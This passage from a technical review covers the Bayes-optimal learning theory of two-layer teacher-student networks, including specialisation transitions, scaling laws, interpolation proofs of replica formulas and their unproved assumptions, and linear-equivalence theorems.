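When α₂ is small, the maximum of the potential has Q = 0. The student has learned the linear part of the teacher and learns S gradually, but none of its units is aligned with any teacher unit. When Q = 0, s and ψ are also 0, so the formula does not depend on the distribution of the weights. Binary and Gaussian teachers with the same mean and variance therefore lead to the same error, which is why this is called the universal phase.

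Write E₂ = 1 + γv̄² − R₂ for the error on S. The stationarity conditions become

E₂ = mmse(x), x = α₂μ₂² / (Δ + g(1) + μ₂²E₂/2),

where mmse(x) is the smallest possible denoising error at signal strength x. This is the matrix sensing problem of the quadratic network with the label noise increased from Δ to Δ + g(1) by the higher Hermite parts.

When k is much larger than d and the readout weights have mean zero, S has nearly independent Gaussian entries and mmse(x) = 1/(1 + x). For the centred ReLU, μ₂²/2 ≈ 0.0796 and g(1) ≈ 0.0113, and with Δ = 0.1 the two conditions reduce to a quadratic equation:

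E₂² + (2α₂ + 0.398) E₂ − 1.398 = 0.

| α₂ = n/d² | Error E₂ on the quadratic part | Optimal error above label noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.091 |
| 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.065 |
| 1 | 0.485 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.298 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 0.133 | 0.022 |
| large | 0 | 0.011 |

The first row equals the error that remains when n/d is large but fixed, so the curve for n ~ d² begins where the curve for n ~ d ends. The last row is the lower limit on the error in the universal phase, and the student can go below it only by aligning its units. A network with k much larger than d does not align its units at any fixed α₂, because specialisation takes a number of examples comparable to the number of weights.

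If μ₂ = 0, as for every odd activation, the student can learn only the linear part in the universal phase, so the error stays constant until the student specialises. For σ(x) = tanh(2x), the linear part accounts for 0.532 of a total variance of 0.635, so the error plateaus at 0.103 above the label noise.

### When the student specialises

In certain cases, the group predicts a transition at a critical value of α₂ that depends on γ. Above this value, the maximum of the potential moves to a positive Q and the student's units align with individual teacher units. The higher Hermite parts stop being noise because an aligned unit reproduces all of them at once, and the distribution of the weights starts to affect the error.

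| Activation | Gaussian weights | Binary (±1) weights |
|---|---|---|
| purely quadratic | no transition | transition |
| with Hermite parts above degree two | transition | transition |

The exception comes from the rotational symmetry of the quadratic network. For k = 75, the rotations have 2,775 continuous parameters. This number grows like d², as fast as the free entropy, so a small amount of extra information cannot identify the teacher's own units. With binary weights, or any higher Hermite part, the only remaining symmetries are relabellings of the units and sign changes. There are 2⁷⁵ · 75! of these, and the logarithm of this count, about 300, is small compared with the 11,250 weights.

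The readout weights determine the order in which units specialise. A unit with a larger |v| contributes more to the label, so its weights can be learned from less data. If all readouts are equal, almost all units specialise together in one transition. If they take a few different magnitudes, there is one transition for each magnitude, starting with the largest. For a continuous distribution, such as Gaussian readouts, the May 2025 paper predicts an infinite sequence of transitions in the limit of large d.

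These statements concern the posterior, not any algorithm. For example, the error of the extended GAMP-RIE follows the universal curve even beyond the transition, because the algorithm by construction never aligns individual units.

### A leave-one-out argument without a quadratic part

Nguyen and Barbier, in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, analyse one hidden unit at a time instead of using replicas. They assume μ₂ = 0 and allow any n much larger than d, so their result also covers sample sizes beyond n ~ d². When n is much larger than d, ordinary regression recovers the linear part, which they remove. They take the teacher's weight vectors to be orthonormal, which gives the same limiting error as Gaussian weights and reduces fluctuations in simulations.

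Let cᵢ = vᵢ²/k be unit i's share of the output variance, so that the shares add up to one.

1. Separate unit i from the rest of the label. The student can already predict the contribution of the other units, except for an error of variance close to ε.
2. Treat this error as Gaussian noise that is independent from one example to the next. Unit i then faces a problem with a single hidden unit and noise variance Δ + ε.
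3. Solve the one-unit problem. The answer depends on the unit's signal-to-noise ratio λ = n cᵢ/[d(Δ + ε)] alone.

In the third step, n is much larger than d and the noise may be strong. The cavity method then gives the condition q/(1 − q) = λg′(q) for the overlap q between the student's unit and the teacher's. This condition can have several solutions. Nguyen and Barbier choose the one that maximises λg(q) + q + ln(1 − q), and call it m(λ). The error ε in turn depends on all the overlaps, which closes the system:

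**qᵢ = m(n cᵢ / [d(Δ + ε)]), ε = Σᵢ cᵢ [g(1) − g(qᵢ)].**

Apart from the Gaussian noise in step 2, the derivation makes two assumptions about the posterior. First, the overlaps between a teacher unit and any student unit other than its partner are small, with a mean square of order 1/d. Second, the overlap between partners concentrates on a fixed value qᵢ, with a mean-square deviation of order 1/d.

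Nguyen and Barbier prove only the assumption about different units, and only for equal readouts. The squared overlaps of all k² pairs add up to Tr(W⁰ᵀW⁰WᵀW), where the rows of W⁰ and W are the weight vectors of the teacher and of a sampled student. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this trace is at most k. When all readouts are equal, the units are interchangeable, so the k(k − 1) pairs of different units have the same average squared overlap, which is at most 1/(k − 1). The proof does not apply to unequal readouts because the units are then no longer interchangeable. Nguyen and Barbier rely on theorems about related inference problems for the concentration of the partners' overlaps.

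### A worked example: the third Hermite polynomial

For σ(x) = (x³ − 3x)/√6 the only non-zero Hermite coefficient is μ₃ = √6, so g(x) = x³. A single unit then maximises λq³ + q + ln(1 − q). At q = 0 this expression is zero, and a positive q does better only if

λ > min_q [−q − ln(1 − q)]/q³.

The minimum is 1.456, at q ≈ 0.645. A unit's overlap is therefore zero while its signal-to-noise ratio is below 1.456, and jumps to 0.645 when the ratio passes this value. The jump occurs because g starts with a cubic term, which near q = 0 is smaller than the entropic penalty of about q²/2. In the one-unit problem, ReLU has no transition and |x| has a continuous one, but both activations are outside the scope of the theory.

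For a whole network with equal readouts and Δ = 0.1, all units have the same overlap q, and the signal-to-noise ratio is a/(1.1 − q³), where a = n/(kd) is the number of examples per weight. The unlearnt solution q = 0 has a ratio of a/1.1, so it satisfies the equations up to a = 1.1 × 1.456 ≈ 1.60. A learnt solution requires a = (1.1 − q³)/[3q(1 − q)], which has a minimum of about 1.20 near q = 0.71. For a between 1.20 and 1.60, both solutions satisfy the fixed-point equations, so these equations alone do not determine q.

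A free entropy can. Nguyen and Barbier propose to choose the overlaps that maximise a potential, which for equal readouts is, per hidden unit,

F(q) = −a ln(Δ + 1 − q³) + q + ln(1 − q).

They describe it as an educated guess that extends the potential of the 2025 papers, because the leave-one-out argument cannot produce it. With Δ = 0.1, the learnt solution overtakes the unlearnt one at a ≈ 1.28, where the overlap jumps from 0 to 0.86 and the error above the noise falls from 1 to 0.37.

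| n/(kd) | Unlearnt solution exists | Overlap of the learnt solution | Its error above noise | Higher potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | yes | none | none | unlearnt |
| 1.25 | yes | 0.832 | 0.424 | unlearnt |
| 1.40 | yes | 0.907 | 0.253 | learnt |
| 2.00 | no | 0.965 | 0.100 | learnt |
| 5.00 | no | 0.992 | 0.025 | learnt |

The two thresholds, 1.28 and 1.60, differ because the fixed-point equations change one unit at a time. At a = 1.4, aligning a single unit while all the others remain unaligned has no benefit, because their full output acts as noise. If all units align together, each reduces the noise for the rest. Nguyen and Barbier's example, with Δ = 0.02 and a = 1.07, has three solutions, with overlaps of 0, about 0.72 and about 0.88, and the potential is highest at 0.

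Unequal readouts spread the specialisation transition over a range of sample sizes. Suppose the readouts take the values ±3/√5 and ±1/√5 with equal probability, a choice that Barbier and colleagues use with other activations. Maximising the corresponding potential at Δ = 0.1 predicts that the half of the units with the larger readouts specialises at about 0.75 examples per weight, where the error drops from 1 to 0.53. The other half specialises at about 1.84 examples per weight, where the error drops from 0.17 to 0.12.

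The point q = 0 remains a local maximum of F however large a is. A message-passing algorithm that starts with no overlap would probably stay there, as it does on the plateau of the committee machine. Nguyen and Barbier also expect a gap between what efficient algorithms achieve and what is possible in principle, because the one-unit problem with strong noise is equivalent to finding a hidden direction in a noisy three-way array (tensor principal component analysis). The known efficient algorithms for that problem need far more signal than is theoretically necessary.

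### Why a cavity argument works here

The success of this argument seems to contradict the May 2025 paper, in which the group doubted that a cavity calculation that removes single variables could be exact for wide networks. Such a calculation works when any few variables become nearly independent under the posterior, and the HCIZ integral in the replica formula suggests that they do not. The group sees this as a possible reason why earlier message-passing algorithms for related matrix problems failed to converge or to match their own theory. Yet the 2026 equations for dense readouts are the same as those of the replica formula at μ₂ = 0.

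The two statements are compatible because the matrix integral disappears from the formula when μ₂ = 0. The error ε then does not depend on R₂, so setting the derivative with respect to R₂ to zero gives R̂₂ = 0, and the two matrix terms −ι(R̂₂ + s) and ι(s) cancel. For Gaussian weights, the optimum over Q̂ turns ψ(Q̂) − ½QQ̂ into ½[Q + ln(1 − Q)]. The formula then contains only a logarithm of the error and one scalar term per readout strength, which is the potential that Nguyen and Barbier propose, up to a constant and an overall factor.

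The sizes of the overlaps explain the same thing for a single unit. Without a quadratic part, the overlaps between units that are not partners sum to order k/d^{3/2}, which vanishes, so the rest of the network looks like independent noise. With a quadratic part they sum to order k/d, which is finite and shared by all the units, so removing one unit leaves a problem that does not reduce to a single unit in noise. Barbier and colleagues accordingly call models with μ₁ = μ₂ = 0 "purely mean-field", and the quadratic network a pure matrix model. ReLU has both a mean-field part and a matrix part, so the doubt about single-variable cavity arguments remains.

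The agreement between the two derivations is good evidence for the formula at μ₂ = 0, but the derivations are not fully independent, since both assume Gaussian outputs or Gaussian noise and both assume that the overlaps concentrate. Nguyen and Barbier do not prove that the network reduces to one-unit problems. A proof would have to control the correlations that the posterior creates between units.

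### Scaling laws for unequal readouts

The fixed-point equations also predict how fast the optimal error decays when some units matter much more than others. Let k_c be the number of units above the threshold λ* of the one-unit problem (1.456 in the example). Nguyen and Barbier show from the equations that each learnt unit contributes an error of order d/n, while each unlearnt unit contributes an error of the order of its share cᵢ:

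ε = Θ(k_c d/n) + Θ(Σ_{i>k_c} cᵢ),

where Θ(·) means "of the order of", up to constant factors.

Take shares that decay as a power law, cᵢ ∝ i^{−2β} with β > ½. The weakest learnt unit has a share of order d/n, so k_c grows like (n/d)^{1/(2β)} until every unit is learnt, which happens when n is of order k^{2β}d. Before that point the unlearnt units contribute an error of order k_c^{1−2β}, the same order as the learnt ones. The error therefore follows two laws:

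- ε ~ (n/d)^{1/(2β) − 1} while the student is still acquiring units,
- ε ~ kd/n once it has acquired all of them and more data only refine their weights.

For β = 1, quadrupling the data doubles the number of learnt units and halves the error in the acquisition regime. Once all units are learnt, quadrupling the data reduces the error to a quarter. With k = 100 and d = 200, the change between the two regimes occurs at around k²d = 2 million examples, or about 100 per weight, up to a constant factor. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* found the same exponents for few hidden units and activations with μ₂ ≠ 0, which suggests that the exponents depend on neither the width nor the activation.

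At n ~ d² and k ~ d, the spread of the readouts decides whether the optimal error vanishes as the network grows.

| Readout weights | Optimal error above noise | Learnt units |
|---|---|---|
| all of similar size, above the transition | order 1 | order d |
| power law, β < ½ | order 1 | order d |
| power law, β = ½ | ln ln d / ln d | d / ln d |
| power law, β > ½ | d^{1/(2β) − 1} | d^{1/(2β)} |
| exponential decay | ln d / d | ln d |
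| only a fixed number non-zero | 1/d | constant |

The teacher units below the threshold act as additional label noise. A teacher with k units is then as hard to learn as one with only the k_c strongest units and noisier labels, so a student of width k_c is wide enough to learn everything that can be learned from the data.

A second hidden layer changes these laws. Nguyen and Barbier adapt the replica potential to hidden layers of widths k₁ and k₂, both proportional to d, for activations with μ₁ = μ₂ = 0. They find that the student learns nothing until the number of examples n reaches order k₁d. At that scale it learns the whole first layer and the strongest units of the second in one jump, because neither layer is useful without the other. After the jump, the error decays as k₁d/n for every choice of readouts. The readouts still determine how many second-layer units the student has learnt,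 but affect the error only through a constant factor.

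## Proofs for networks with few hidden units

For one hidden unit, the replica-symmetric formula has been proved under mild assumptions. For two or more, Aubin and colleagues proved it by the same method, but they had to assume one inequality. Both proofs gradually deform the learning problem into the two small estimation problems inside the formula and track how the free entropy changes, without extrapolating in the number of replicas.

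### The theorem for one unit

Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, treat labels of the form

y = φ(h, A) + √Δ Z, with h = w⁰ · x/√d,

where φ is the output function, A stands for any randomness in the teacher, and Z is Gaussian noise. They prove that, when n and d grow at a fixed ratio α₁ = n/d,

**lim E ln Z(D)/d = sup_q inf_r { ψ(r) + α₁Ψ(q) − ½rq }.**

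This is the replica-symmetric formula with numbers q and r in place of matrices. The hypotheses are weak:

- The weights are independent draws from a distribution with a finite third moment and at least two possible values.
- The input entries are independent, with mean zero, variance one and bounded third moments. They need not be Gaussian.
- The labels have a bounded moment of some order above two.
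- φ is continuous in h almost everywhere, and the label really depends on h.
- Either Δ is positive, however small, or φ takes only whole-number values, as class labels can.

Gaussian and binary weights satisfy the conditions, as do ReLU, absolute-value and sign units. The last condition is included because noiseless real-valued labels can determine the weights so precisely that the free entropy has no finite limit.

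The theorem also proves the rule for choosing among several solutions of the replica equations: the one with the highest free entropy counts.

The optimal error follows from the free entropy through the I-MMSE relation. When a student observes a signal through Gaussian noise, the derivative of the mutual information with respect to the signal strength is half the smallest possible squared error. If q* is the maximiser, the error above the label noise tends to

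E φ(V)² − E_V [E_u φ(√q* V + √(1−q*) u)]²,

for weights of variance one, a deterministic φ, and V and u standard Gaussian. For a linear unit this is 1 − q*, the value found earlier. The result holds whenever the maximiser is unique, which is the case for almost every α₁. If all moments of the weight distribution are finite, the absolute value of the student–teacher overlap also converges to q*. The absolute value allows for the sign ambiguity described earlier.

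Previously, only the linear unit with Gaussian noise had such a proof. The theorem proved several decades-old replica results, including the jump to perfect learning at n/d ≈ 1.249 for a sign unit with binary weights.

It also makes new results possible. Defilippis and colleagues apply it to a single unit with an even activation and a weak signal, y = √λ σ(h) + Z with small λ. They expand Ψ for small λ and prove that a non-zero overlap is possible in principle once n/d exceeds order 1/λ. By the weak-signal expansion already described, AMP needs n/d of order λ^(−b), where b is the noise sensitivity exponent. With b = 2 and λ = 0.01, the two requirements are of order 100d and 10,000d examples, up to constant factors. Both requirements are proved, but the larger one is proved only for AMP, not for every efficient algorithm.

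### A path from the real problem to two solvable ones

In *The adaptive interpolation method* (2017), Jean Barbier and Nicolas Macris developed the method behind the one-unit proof and used it to estimate matrices and tensors from noisy observations. Aubin and colleagues extended it to k hidden units. The description below assumes that the k weights attached to one input coordinate are uncorrelated and have variance one.

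Let t run from 0 to 1. At position t, the student receives two kinds of data. For each example it receives a label drawn from P_out(· | S), where

S = √(1−t) h⁰ + R₂(t)^{1/2} V + (tI − R₂(t))^{1/2} U.

Here h⁰ is the list of the teacher's k hidden inputs, and V and U are Gaussian vectors with k entries. The student knows V and does not know U. For each input coordinate i, it also receives a noisy observation of the k teacher weights attached to that coordinate,

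Yᵢ = R₁(t)^{1/2} w⁰ᵢ + Zᵢ.

The matrices R₁(t) and R₂(t) are the integrals from 0 to t of two functions r and q, which can be chosen freely in the proof.

At t = 0 the labels are the real ones and the observations Yᵢ are pure noise, so this is the original learning problem. At t = 1 the inputs no longer appear. Each Yᵢ then involves only its own k weights, which gives the first small problem in the replica formula, and each label involves only its own V and U, which gives the second. The covariance of S is the identity for every t, so the labels have the same distribution along the whole path.

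Write f(t) for the free entropy per input dimension at position t. Then f(0) is the quantity to be computed, and

f(1) = ψ(∫r) + α₁Ψ(∫q) − ½ Tr ∫r,

where the integrals run over the whole path and both ends omit the same constant. The rest of the proof computes the difference between f(1) and f(0).

### The derivative of the free entropy

The free entropy changes with t for two reasons: the law of the data changes, and so does the posterior that the student calculates from them. The second contribution is the posterior average of a derivative. By the Nishimori identity, the teacher can replace the sampled student in it, and the result averages to zero. Only the first contribution remains, and it contains products of Gaussian variables with functions of them. Gaussian integration by parts, E[Z g(Z)] = E g′(Z), turns these into overlaps:

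f′(t) = ½ Tr[r(q − I)] − ½ E⟨Tr[(G − r)(Q − q)]⟩ + a vanishing term.

Q is the k × k overlap between the teacher's weights and those of a sampled student at position t. G is a similar matrix for the labels, equal to 1/d times the sum over examples of the product of two gradients of ln P_out, one evaluated at the teacher's hidden inputs and one at the student's.

The first term is explicit, and the second is the remainder. In some simpler models the remainder is a perfect square, and its sign immediately gives one of the two bounds needed. Here it is a product of two different fluctuations and has no definite sign, so the proof has to make it vanish. Older interpolation proofs fixed the path in advance, with R₁ and R₂ growing linearly in t. The adaptive method chooses

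q(t) = E⟨Q⟩ at position t.

This choice is implicit because E⟨Q⟩ depends on R₁(t) and R₂(t). It amounts to a differential equation for the path, and standard theorems guarantee a unique solution. The Nishimori identity implies that E⟨Q⟩ and I − E⟨Q⟩ are both positive semi-definite, so the matrix square roots in the definition of S exist.

If Q also concentrates around its mean, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the remainder vanishes as d grows. Integrating f′(t) then gives the sum rule

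**f(0) = ψ(∫r) + α₁Ψ(∫q) − ½ ∫Tr[r(t) q(t)] dt + a vanishing term.**

It already resembles the replica formula. The function r is still free, and two choices of it give the two bounds.

### Two bounds that meet

The lower bound comes from setting r(t) to a constant matrix r. The right-hand side of the sum rule then becomes the replica expression evaluated at r and the average of q(t). This average is unknown, but the expression is at least its infimum over q. Since this holds for every r, f(0) is at least sup_r inf_q of the expression.

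The proof of the upper bound sets r(t) = 2α₁∇Ψ(q(t)), so that one of the two replica equations holds at every point of the path. Since ψ and Ψ are convex, Jensen's inequality bounds the right-hand side above by the average over t of the replica expression at r(t) and q(t). For fixed r this expression is convex in q, and the choice of r(t) makes q(t) its minimiser. Each value in the average is therefore the infimum over q at r = r(t), which is at most the sup_r inf_q of the expression.

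The linear unit with α₁ = 2 and Δ = 0.5 illustrates both bounds. Holding r constant at 1 gives a lower bound of −3.090 on the free entropy, and r = 4 gives −2.949. The best constant, r = 2.562, gives −2.866, which is the exact value. On the path for the upper bound, r(t) stays at 2.562 and q(t) at 0.719 throughout when d is large. The path replaces one source of information with the other while the student's knowledge of the teacher stays the same. At t = 0.5, the labels and the direct observations each supply a signal strength of 1.281 about every weight.

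### Why the overlap concentrates

The sum rule requires Q to be nearly the same for every data set and every sampled student. The proof ensures this by giving the student a faint hint, as in the earlier one-unit argument for replica symmetry. The path starts from small positive matrices R₁(0) = ε₁ and R₂(0) = ε₂, whose size s tends slowly to zero as d grows. The hint changes the free entropy by at most a constant times s, so it does not affect the limit.

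Barbier (2019), in *Overlap matrix concentration in optimal Bayesian inference*, proved the required concentration for overlap matrices. The proof starts with the argument already given for one unit. The average overlap is bounded, so it can rise steeply only in a narrow range of hint strengths. Its rate of increase is essentially d times the posterior variance of a quantity closely related to Q, so this variance, averaged over a range of width s, is at most of order 1/(sd). The Nishimori identity then gives a bound for Q itself, weaker by a square root. This last step is harder for matrices than for a single unit because Q is not symmetric, since the overlap of teacher unit 1 with student unit 2 differs from that of teacher unit 2 with student unit 1.

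This controls the differences between students sampled from the same posterior. To control the differences between data sets as well, Barbier assumes that ln Z(D)/d varies by at most order 1/√d from one data set to another, which is straightforward to prove when the examples are independent, as they are for committee machines. The total variance of Q, averaged over hints, is then at most of order (s⁴d)^(−1/6).

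Such rates are useful only in the limit of infinite d. In the one-unit proof, the hint has strength between s and 2s, where s = ½ d^(−1/16), and the bound on the variance shrinks like d^(−1/8). At d = 10,000, s is 0.28, and a hint of that strength would by itself give a student an overlap of 0.22 with Gaussian teacher weights. Making the bound on the variance ten times smaller requires a d 100 million times larger. The theorem therefore gives no error bar for the AMP experiments at d = 10,000, which agree with the formula far better than these rates guarantee.

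### The theorem for k units

The committee-machine theorem concerns labels y = φ(h, A) + √Δ Z with Δ > 0. Here h is now the list of k hidden inputs, and k stays fixed as n and d grow. Aubin and colleagues assume the following.

- **(H1)** The distribution of the k weights attached to one input coordinate has bounded support. These k weights may be correlated with one another.
- **(H2)** φ is bounded and twice continuously differentiable in h, with bounded first and second derivatives.
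- **(H3)** The input entries are independent standard Gaussian numbers.
- **Assumption 1**, a condition on the path, explained below.

Under these four conditions, E ln Z(D)/d converges to the replica-symmetric formula for k units, with the supremum over r outside and the infimum over q inside. If the k weights are correlated, their covariance matrix replaces the identity in that formula.

H1 bounds the overlaps, H2 bounds the matrix G in the remainder, and H3 permits the integration by parts. As stated, these hypotheses exclude most of the networks the paper later studies, because Gaussian weights violate H1 and sign units violate H2. A remark after the theorem relaxes them, using the approximation arguments of the one-unit proof. A finite second moment then replaces H1, H2 is dropped, and the inputs need only independent, identically distributed entries with mean zero, variance one and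 a finite third moment. The noise may be zero if the labels are discrete. The formulas behind the two-unit learning curves therefore depend on this remark as well as on the theorem.

Since φ can be any function of the k hidden inputs, the theorem also covers deeper networks with a fixed number of units per layer, provided the student knows all the weights above the first layer.

### Assumption 1

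The unproved condition is needed because the concentration result and the proof average over different quantities. The concentration result holds on average over the strength of the hint, which at position t is given by R₁(t) and R₂(t). The proof averages over the initial values ε₁ and ε₂. If the path mapped a wide range of initial values into a tiny region where the overlap fluctuates, the fluctuations would be large on average over the initial values even though they are small on average over R₁ and R₂.

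The proof excludes this by requiring that the map from (ε₁, ε₂) to (R₁(t), R₂(t)) does not shrink volumes, which means that its Jacobian determinant is at least one. By Liouville's formula, the determinant is the exponential of an integral over the path. The integrand is the sum, over the independent entries of R₁ and R₂, of the derivative of each entry's speed with respect to the entry itself. It is enough for this sum, which has two parts, to be non-negative.

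The R₁ part matters only for the upper bound, where R₁ moves at speed 2α₁∇Ψ(E⟨Q⟩). By the chain rule, the sum is the trace of a product of two operators, the second derivative of Ψ and the derivative of E⟨Q⟩ with respect to R₁. The first is positive semi-definite because Ψ is convex. The second is positive semi-definite because R₁ is the strength of a Gaussian observation and E⟨Q⟩ is, up to constants, the gradient of a convex function of R₁. The trace of a product of two positive semi-definite operators is nonnegative, which proves this half.

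The R₂ part is needed for both bounds, since R₂ always moves at speed E⟨Q⟩. Assumption 1 states that

**Σ_{l≤l′} ∂E⟨Q_{ll′}⟩ / ∂(R₂)_{ll′} ≥ 0.**

Aubin and colleagues could not prove the half that concerns R₂. The lemma printed in their paper swaps the names of the two speeds, but its proof and the differential equations show that this is the unproved half. The argument for R₁ does not work for R₂, because E⟨Q⟩ is a slope of the free entropy with respect to R₁. Its derivative with respect to R₂ is therefore a mixed second derivative, and convexity does not determine the sign of a sum of such derivatives.

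The difficulty disappears for one unit. Increasing R₂ gives the student more information about the hidden inputs, so its overlap with the teacher cannot fall and the single derivative is non-negative. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues prove that their path satisfies the volume condition, so their theorem needs no such assumption. With k units, increasing R₂ by a positive semi-definite matrix still increases E⟨Q⟩ by a positive semi-definite matrix, but this does not imply the inequality. For example, the map M ↦ Tr(M) I − M sends every positive semi-definite 2 × 2 matrix to another one. Its diagonal entries contribute 0 to the corresponding sum and its off-diagonal entry contributes −1, so the total is negative.

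A consistency check supports the assumption. If the replica formula is correct for every problem along the path, differentiating its equations gives the limiting value of the sum, which is non-negative wherever the formula has a stable, unique maximum. This does not prove the assumption, because it presupposes the result and because the assumption concerns finite d as well as the limit. The proof would also work if the sum were only bounded below by a constant −C that does not depend on d, since volumes would then shrink by at most a factor e^(−C). However, no known bound excludes large negative values, which could arise because a derivative of the overlap can in principle be of order d.

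### Has anyone removed the assumption?

A limited search of work up to December 2026 found no proof of the committee-machine formula that dispenses with Assumption 1.

Barbier's concentration theorem does not remove the assumption. It gives concentration on average over hints, and Aubin and colleagues already use it in their proof, where the volume condition allows them to apply it along the path. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) restated the committee-machine theorem with the assumption still in place.

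Work on broader classes of models has not filled the gap either. *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks* (2025) studies labels that depend on a few projections of each element of a sequence, and derives the optimal performance from a heuristic replica calculation. Defilippis and colleagues give the most recent statement of the k-unit result in a March 2026 paper, presenting the convergence of the overlap as a theorem "under a technical assumption". They attribute the theorem to Aubin and colleagues and to two 2020 papers, one by Barbier and Reeves and one by Reeves. Those two papers would be the first places to look for an unconditional argument. In their remark on the theorem, Defilippis and colleagues discuss only the need for a hint about the weights, not the volume condition.

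The Hamilton–Jacobi method is another possible route. It treats the free entropy as a function F(t, h₁, h₂) of three variables: the share t of the hidden input that comes from the real data, the known share h₁, and the strength h₂ of the direct observations. (Here t = 1 is the real problem.) For one unit, the slopes with respect to h₁ and h₂ are half of the averages of G and Q, and the slope with respect to t is half of the average of their product. If Q concentrates, the average of the product is the product of the averages, so in the limit

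∂F/∂t = 2 (∂F/∂h₁)(∂F/∂h₂).

This is a Hamilton–Jacobi equation. The solvable problem at t = 0 provides its initial condition, and its solution at t = 1 is the free entropy of the real problem. The method does not change variables along an adaptive path, so it needs no Jacobian condition. It is therefore a natural candidate for removing Assumption 1, but the neural-network theorem proved with it, by Chen and Xia, is about a different problem.

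### Recovering the input of a network with known weights

Chen and Xia (2021), in *Free Energy of Multi-Layer Generalized Linear Models*, study the problem of recovering a network's input from one noisy copy of its final output when the random weights are known. The network can have any fixed number of layers L, all with widths proportional to the input dimension. Chen and Xia prove an explicit formula for the limiting free entropy.

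The names are confusingly close, because both theorems concern the free entropy of a random multi-layer network with a hidden signal. The two problems coincide for a single layer. The label h = w · x/√d is symmetric in w and x, so one can regard either as the unknown, and the formula of Chen and Xia then has the same stationary points as the one-unit formula. With a hidden layer they separate:

| | Learning the weights | Recovering the input |
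|---|---|---|
| Known | n inputs and their labels | all weights and one noisy output |
| Unknown | kd first-layer weights | one input vector |
| Hidden width in the theorem | fixed as d grows | proportional to the input dimension |
| Order parameter | one k × k overlap matrix | a few numbers per layer |
| Status | proved under Assumption 1 | proved |

The second problem is easier because the weights in different layers are independent and known, so the layers can be treated one after another. The free entropy of the network with L − 1 layers serves as the initial condition of the Hamilton–Jacobi equation for L layers, and repeating this step L times gives a formula with L nested sup-inf pairs. The proof assumes a bounded input with independent entries, Gaussian weights, and bounded activations, where the activation of layer l has bounded derivatives up to order 2ˡ. An earlier proof by adaptive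 interpolation covered two layers and needed only two derivatives. Neither result concerns generalisation from examples, so neither is a theorem about wide students, even though the hidden width is proportional.

### What the committee-machine theorem leaves out

Even under Assumption 1, the theorem covers only the free entropy. Deriving the generalisation error also requires the overlap to converge, and for k units Aubin and colleagues prove this only for a student that receives the hint. For one unit, the corresponding result on the error needs no hint. The hint removes ambiguities that do not affect predictions, so filling this gap is unlikely to change the predicted error.

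The proof also requires the student to have exactly the teacher's form. The replica method still applies when the student has more or fewer hidden units than the teacher, but Aubin and colleagues state that their proof does not generalise easily to that case. A mismatched student does not satisfy the Nishimori identity, so the derivative keeps its second contribution and the overlap is not guaranteed to concentrate. For the same reason, the proof does not cover students that minimise a training loss.

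The theorem holds for each fixed k, so the thresholds for many units, such as n/(kd) ≈ 7.65 for sign units, are still predictions. A proof would have to control the maximiser of the formula as k grows, without assuming that the overlap matrix has the symmetric two-number form. The theorem of Defilippis and colleagues for even activations needs neither that form nor Assumption 1, because it concerns only when AMP starts to learn, which depends on the stability of state evolution at zero overlap.

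The interpolation proof cannot be pushed directly to wide networks either, because the constant that bounds the remainder diverges as k grows.

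## Proofs for wide networks with linearly many samples

Cui and colleagues predicted that, when n, d and k grow in proportion, a wide random teacher is exactly as hard to learn as one linear unit with extra label noise. Two theorems, from 2023 and 2025, address this prediction by bounding the difference between the network and the noisy linear unit, without computing the network's free entropy directly. The one-unit theorem then gives the formula for the linear unit.

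### The 2023 theorem needs a very wide hidden layer

Camilli, Tieplova and Barbier (2023), in *Fundamental limits of overparametrized shallow neural networks for supervised learning*, study labels of the form

y = f(λ⁰(x)) + √Δ Z, where λ⁰(x) is the output of the two-layer teacher.

The inputs, the inner weights and the readout weights are all standard Gaussian, and the student has to learn both layers. The linear model has the same f and the same noise Z, but it replaces λ⁰(x) with

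μ₁ u · x/√d + √ν ξ,

where u is a Gaussian vector with d entries, ξ is fresh Gaussian noise for each example, and ν = E σ(z)² − μ₁² as before. (The theorem prints the square of this variance, but its proof gives the variance itself.) The activation σ must be odd and Lipschitz, with three derivatives, of which the second and third are bounded. The function f and its first two derivatives must be bounded, which excludes plain regression, where f is the identity.

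Under these conditions, the mutual information per example between teacher and data differs between the two models by at most

**O( √[ (1 + n/d) (n/k + n/d^{3/2} + 1/√d) ] ).**

For the linear model, this mutual information is computed with ξ as part of the unknown teacher. Whenever the bound tends to zero, the difference between the two models' Bayes-optimal errors does too. The theorem gives no rate for the errors, because the proof obtains them from the mutual information through the I-MMSE relation, and this step preserves convergence without bounding its rate.

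The term n/k is the main limitation, because it vanishes only if the network has many more hidden units than there are examples. The theorem therefore does not cover n, d and k of the same order, and Camilli and colleagues state that they cannot tell whether the equivalence holds there. If k is proportional to d, the theorem requires n much smaller than d, and the optimal error is then the same as with no data because so few examples leave almost every input direction unexplored. The theorem is informative about learning only when k is much larger than d. It then gives the full learning curve of the linear unit for n ~ d, and it extends to larger samples as long as n is much smaller than d^{5/4} and k is much larger than n²/d.

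### The 2025 theorem covers the proportional regime

Camilli, Tieplova and colleagues (2025), in *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models*, removed this limitation and allowed any fixed number of hidden layers. Let m be the smallest of the input dimension and the hidden widths. The difference in mutual information per example is then at most

**O( (1 + √(n/m) + n/m) / √m ).**

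When n, d and k grow in proportion, this bound is of order 1/√d, so the theorem covers the regime in which the prediction was made. The bound also vanishes for larger samples, as long as n is much smaller than m^{3/2}. The optimal errors again converge to the same value, but the theorem gives no rate. The activation must be odd with two bounded derivatives, and so must f, although f itself no longer has to be bounded. The theorem as stated therefore includes plain regression.

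The table evaluates both bounds at d = 10,000, leaving out their unknown constants. The numbers are useful only for comparing rows and columns.

| n | k | 2023 bound | 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.4 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 10.5 | 0.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 101 | 1.1 |

The last row is at n = d^{3/2}, or one million examples, where the 2025 bound stops being informative. For an odd activation, the linear equivalence should last until the student specialises, which happens at a number of examples proportional to d², of order 100 million here. Between these two sample sizes, the equivalence is predicted but not proved.

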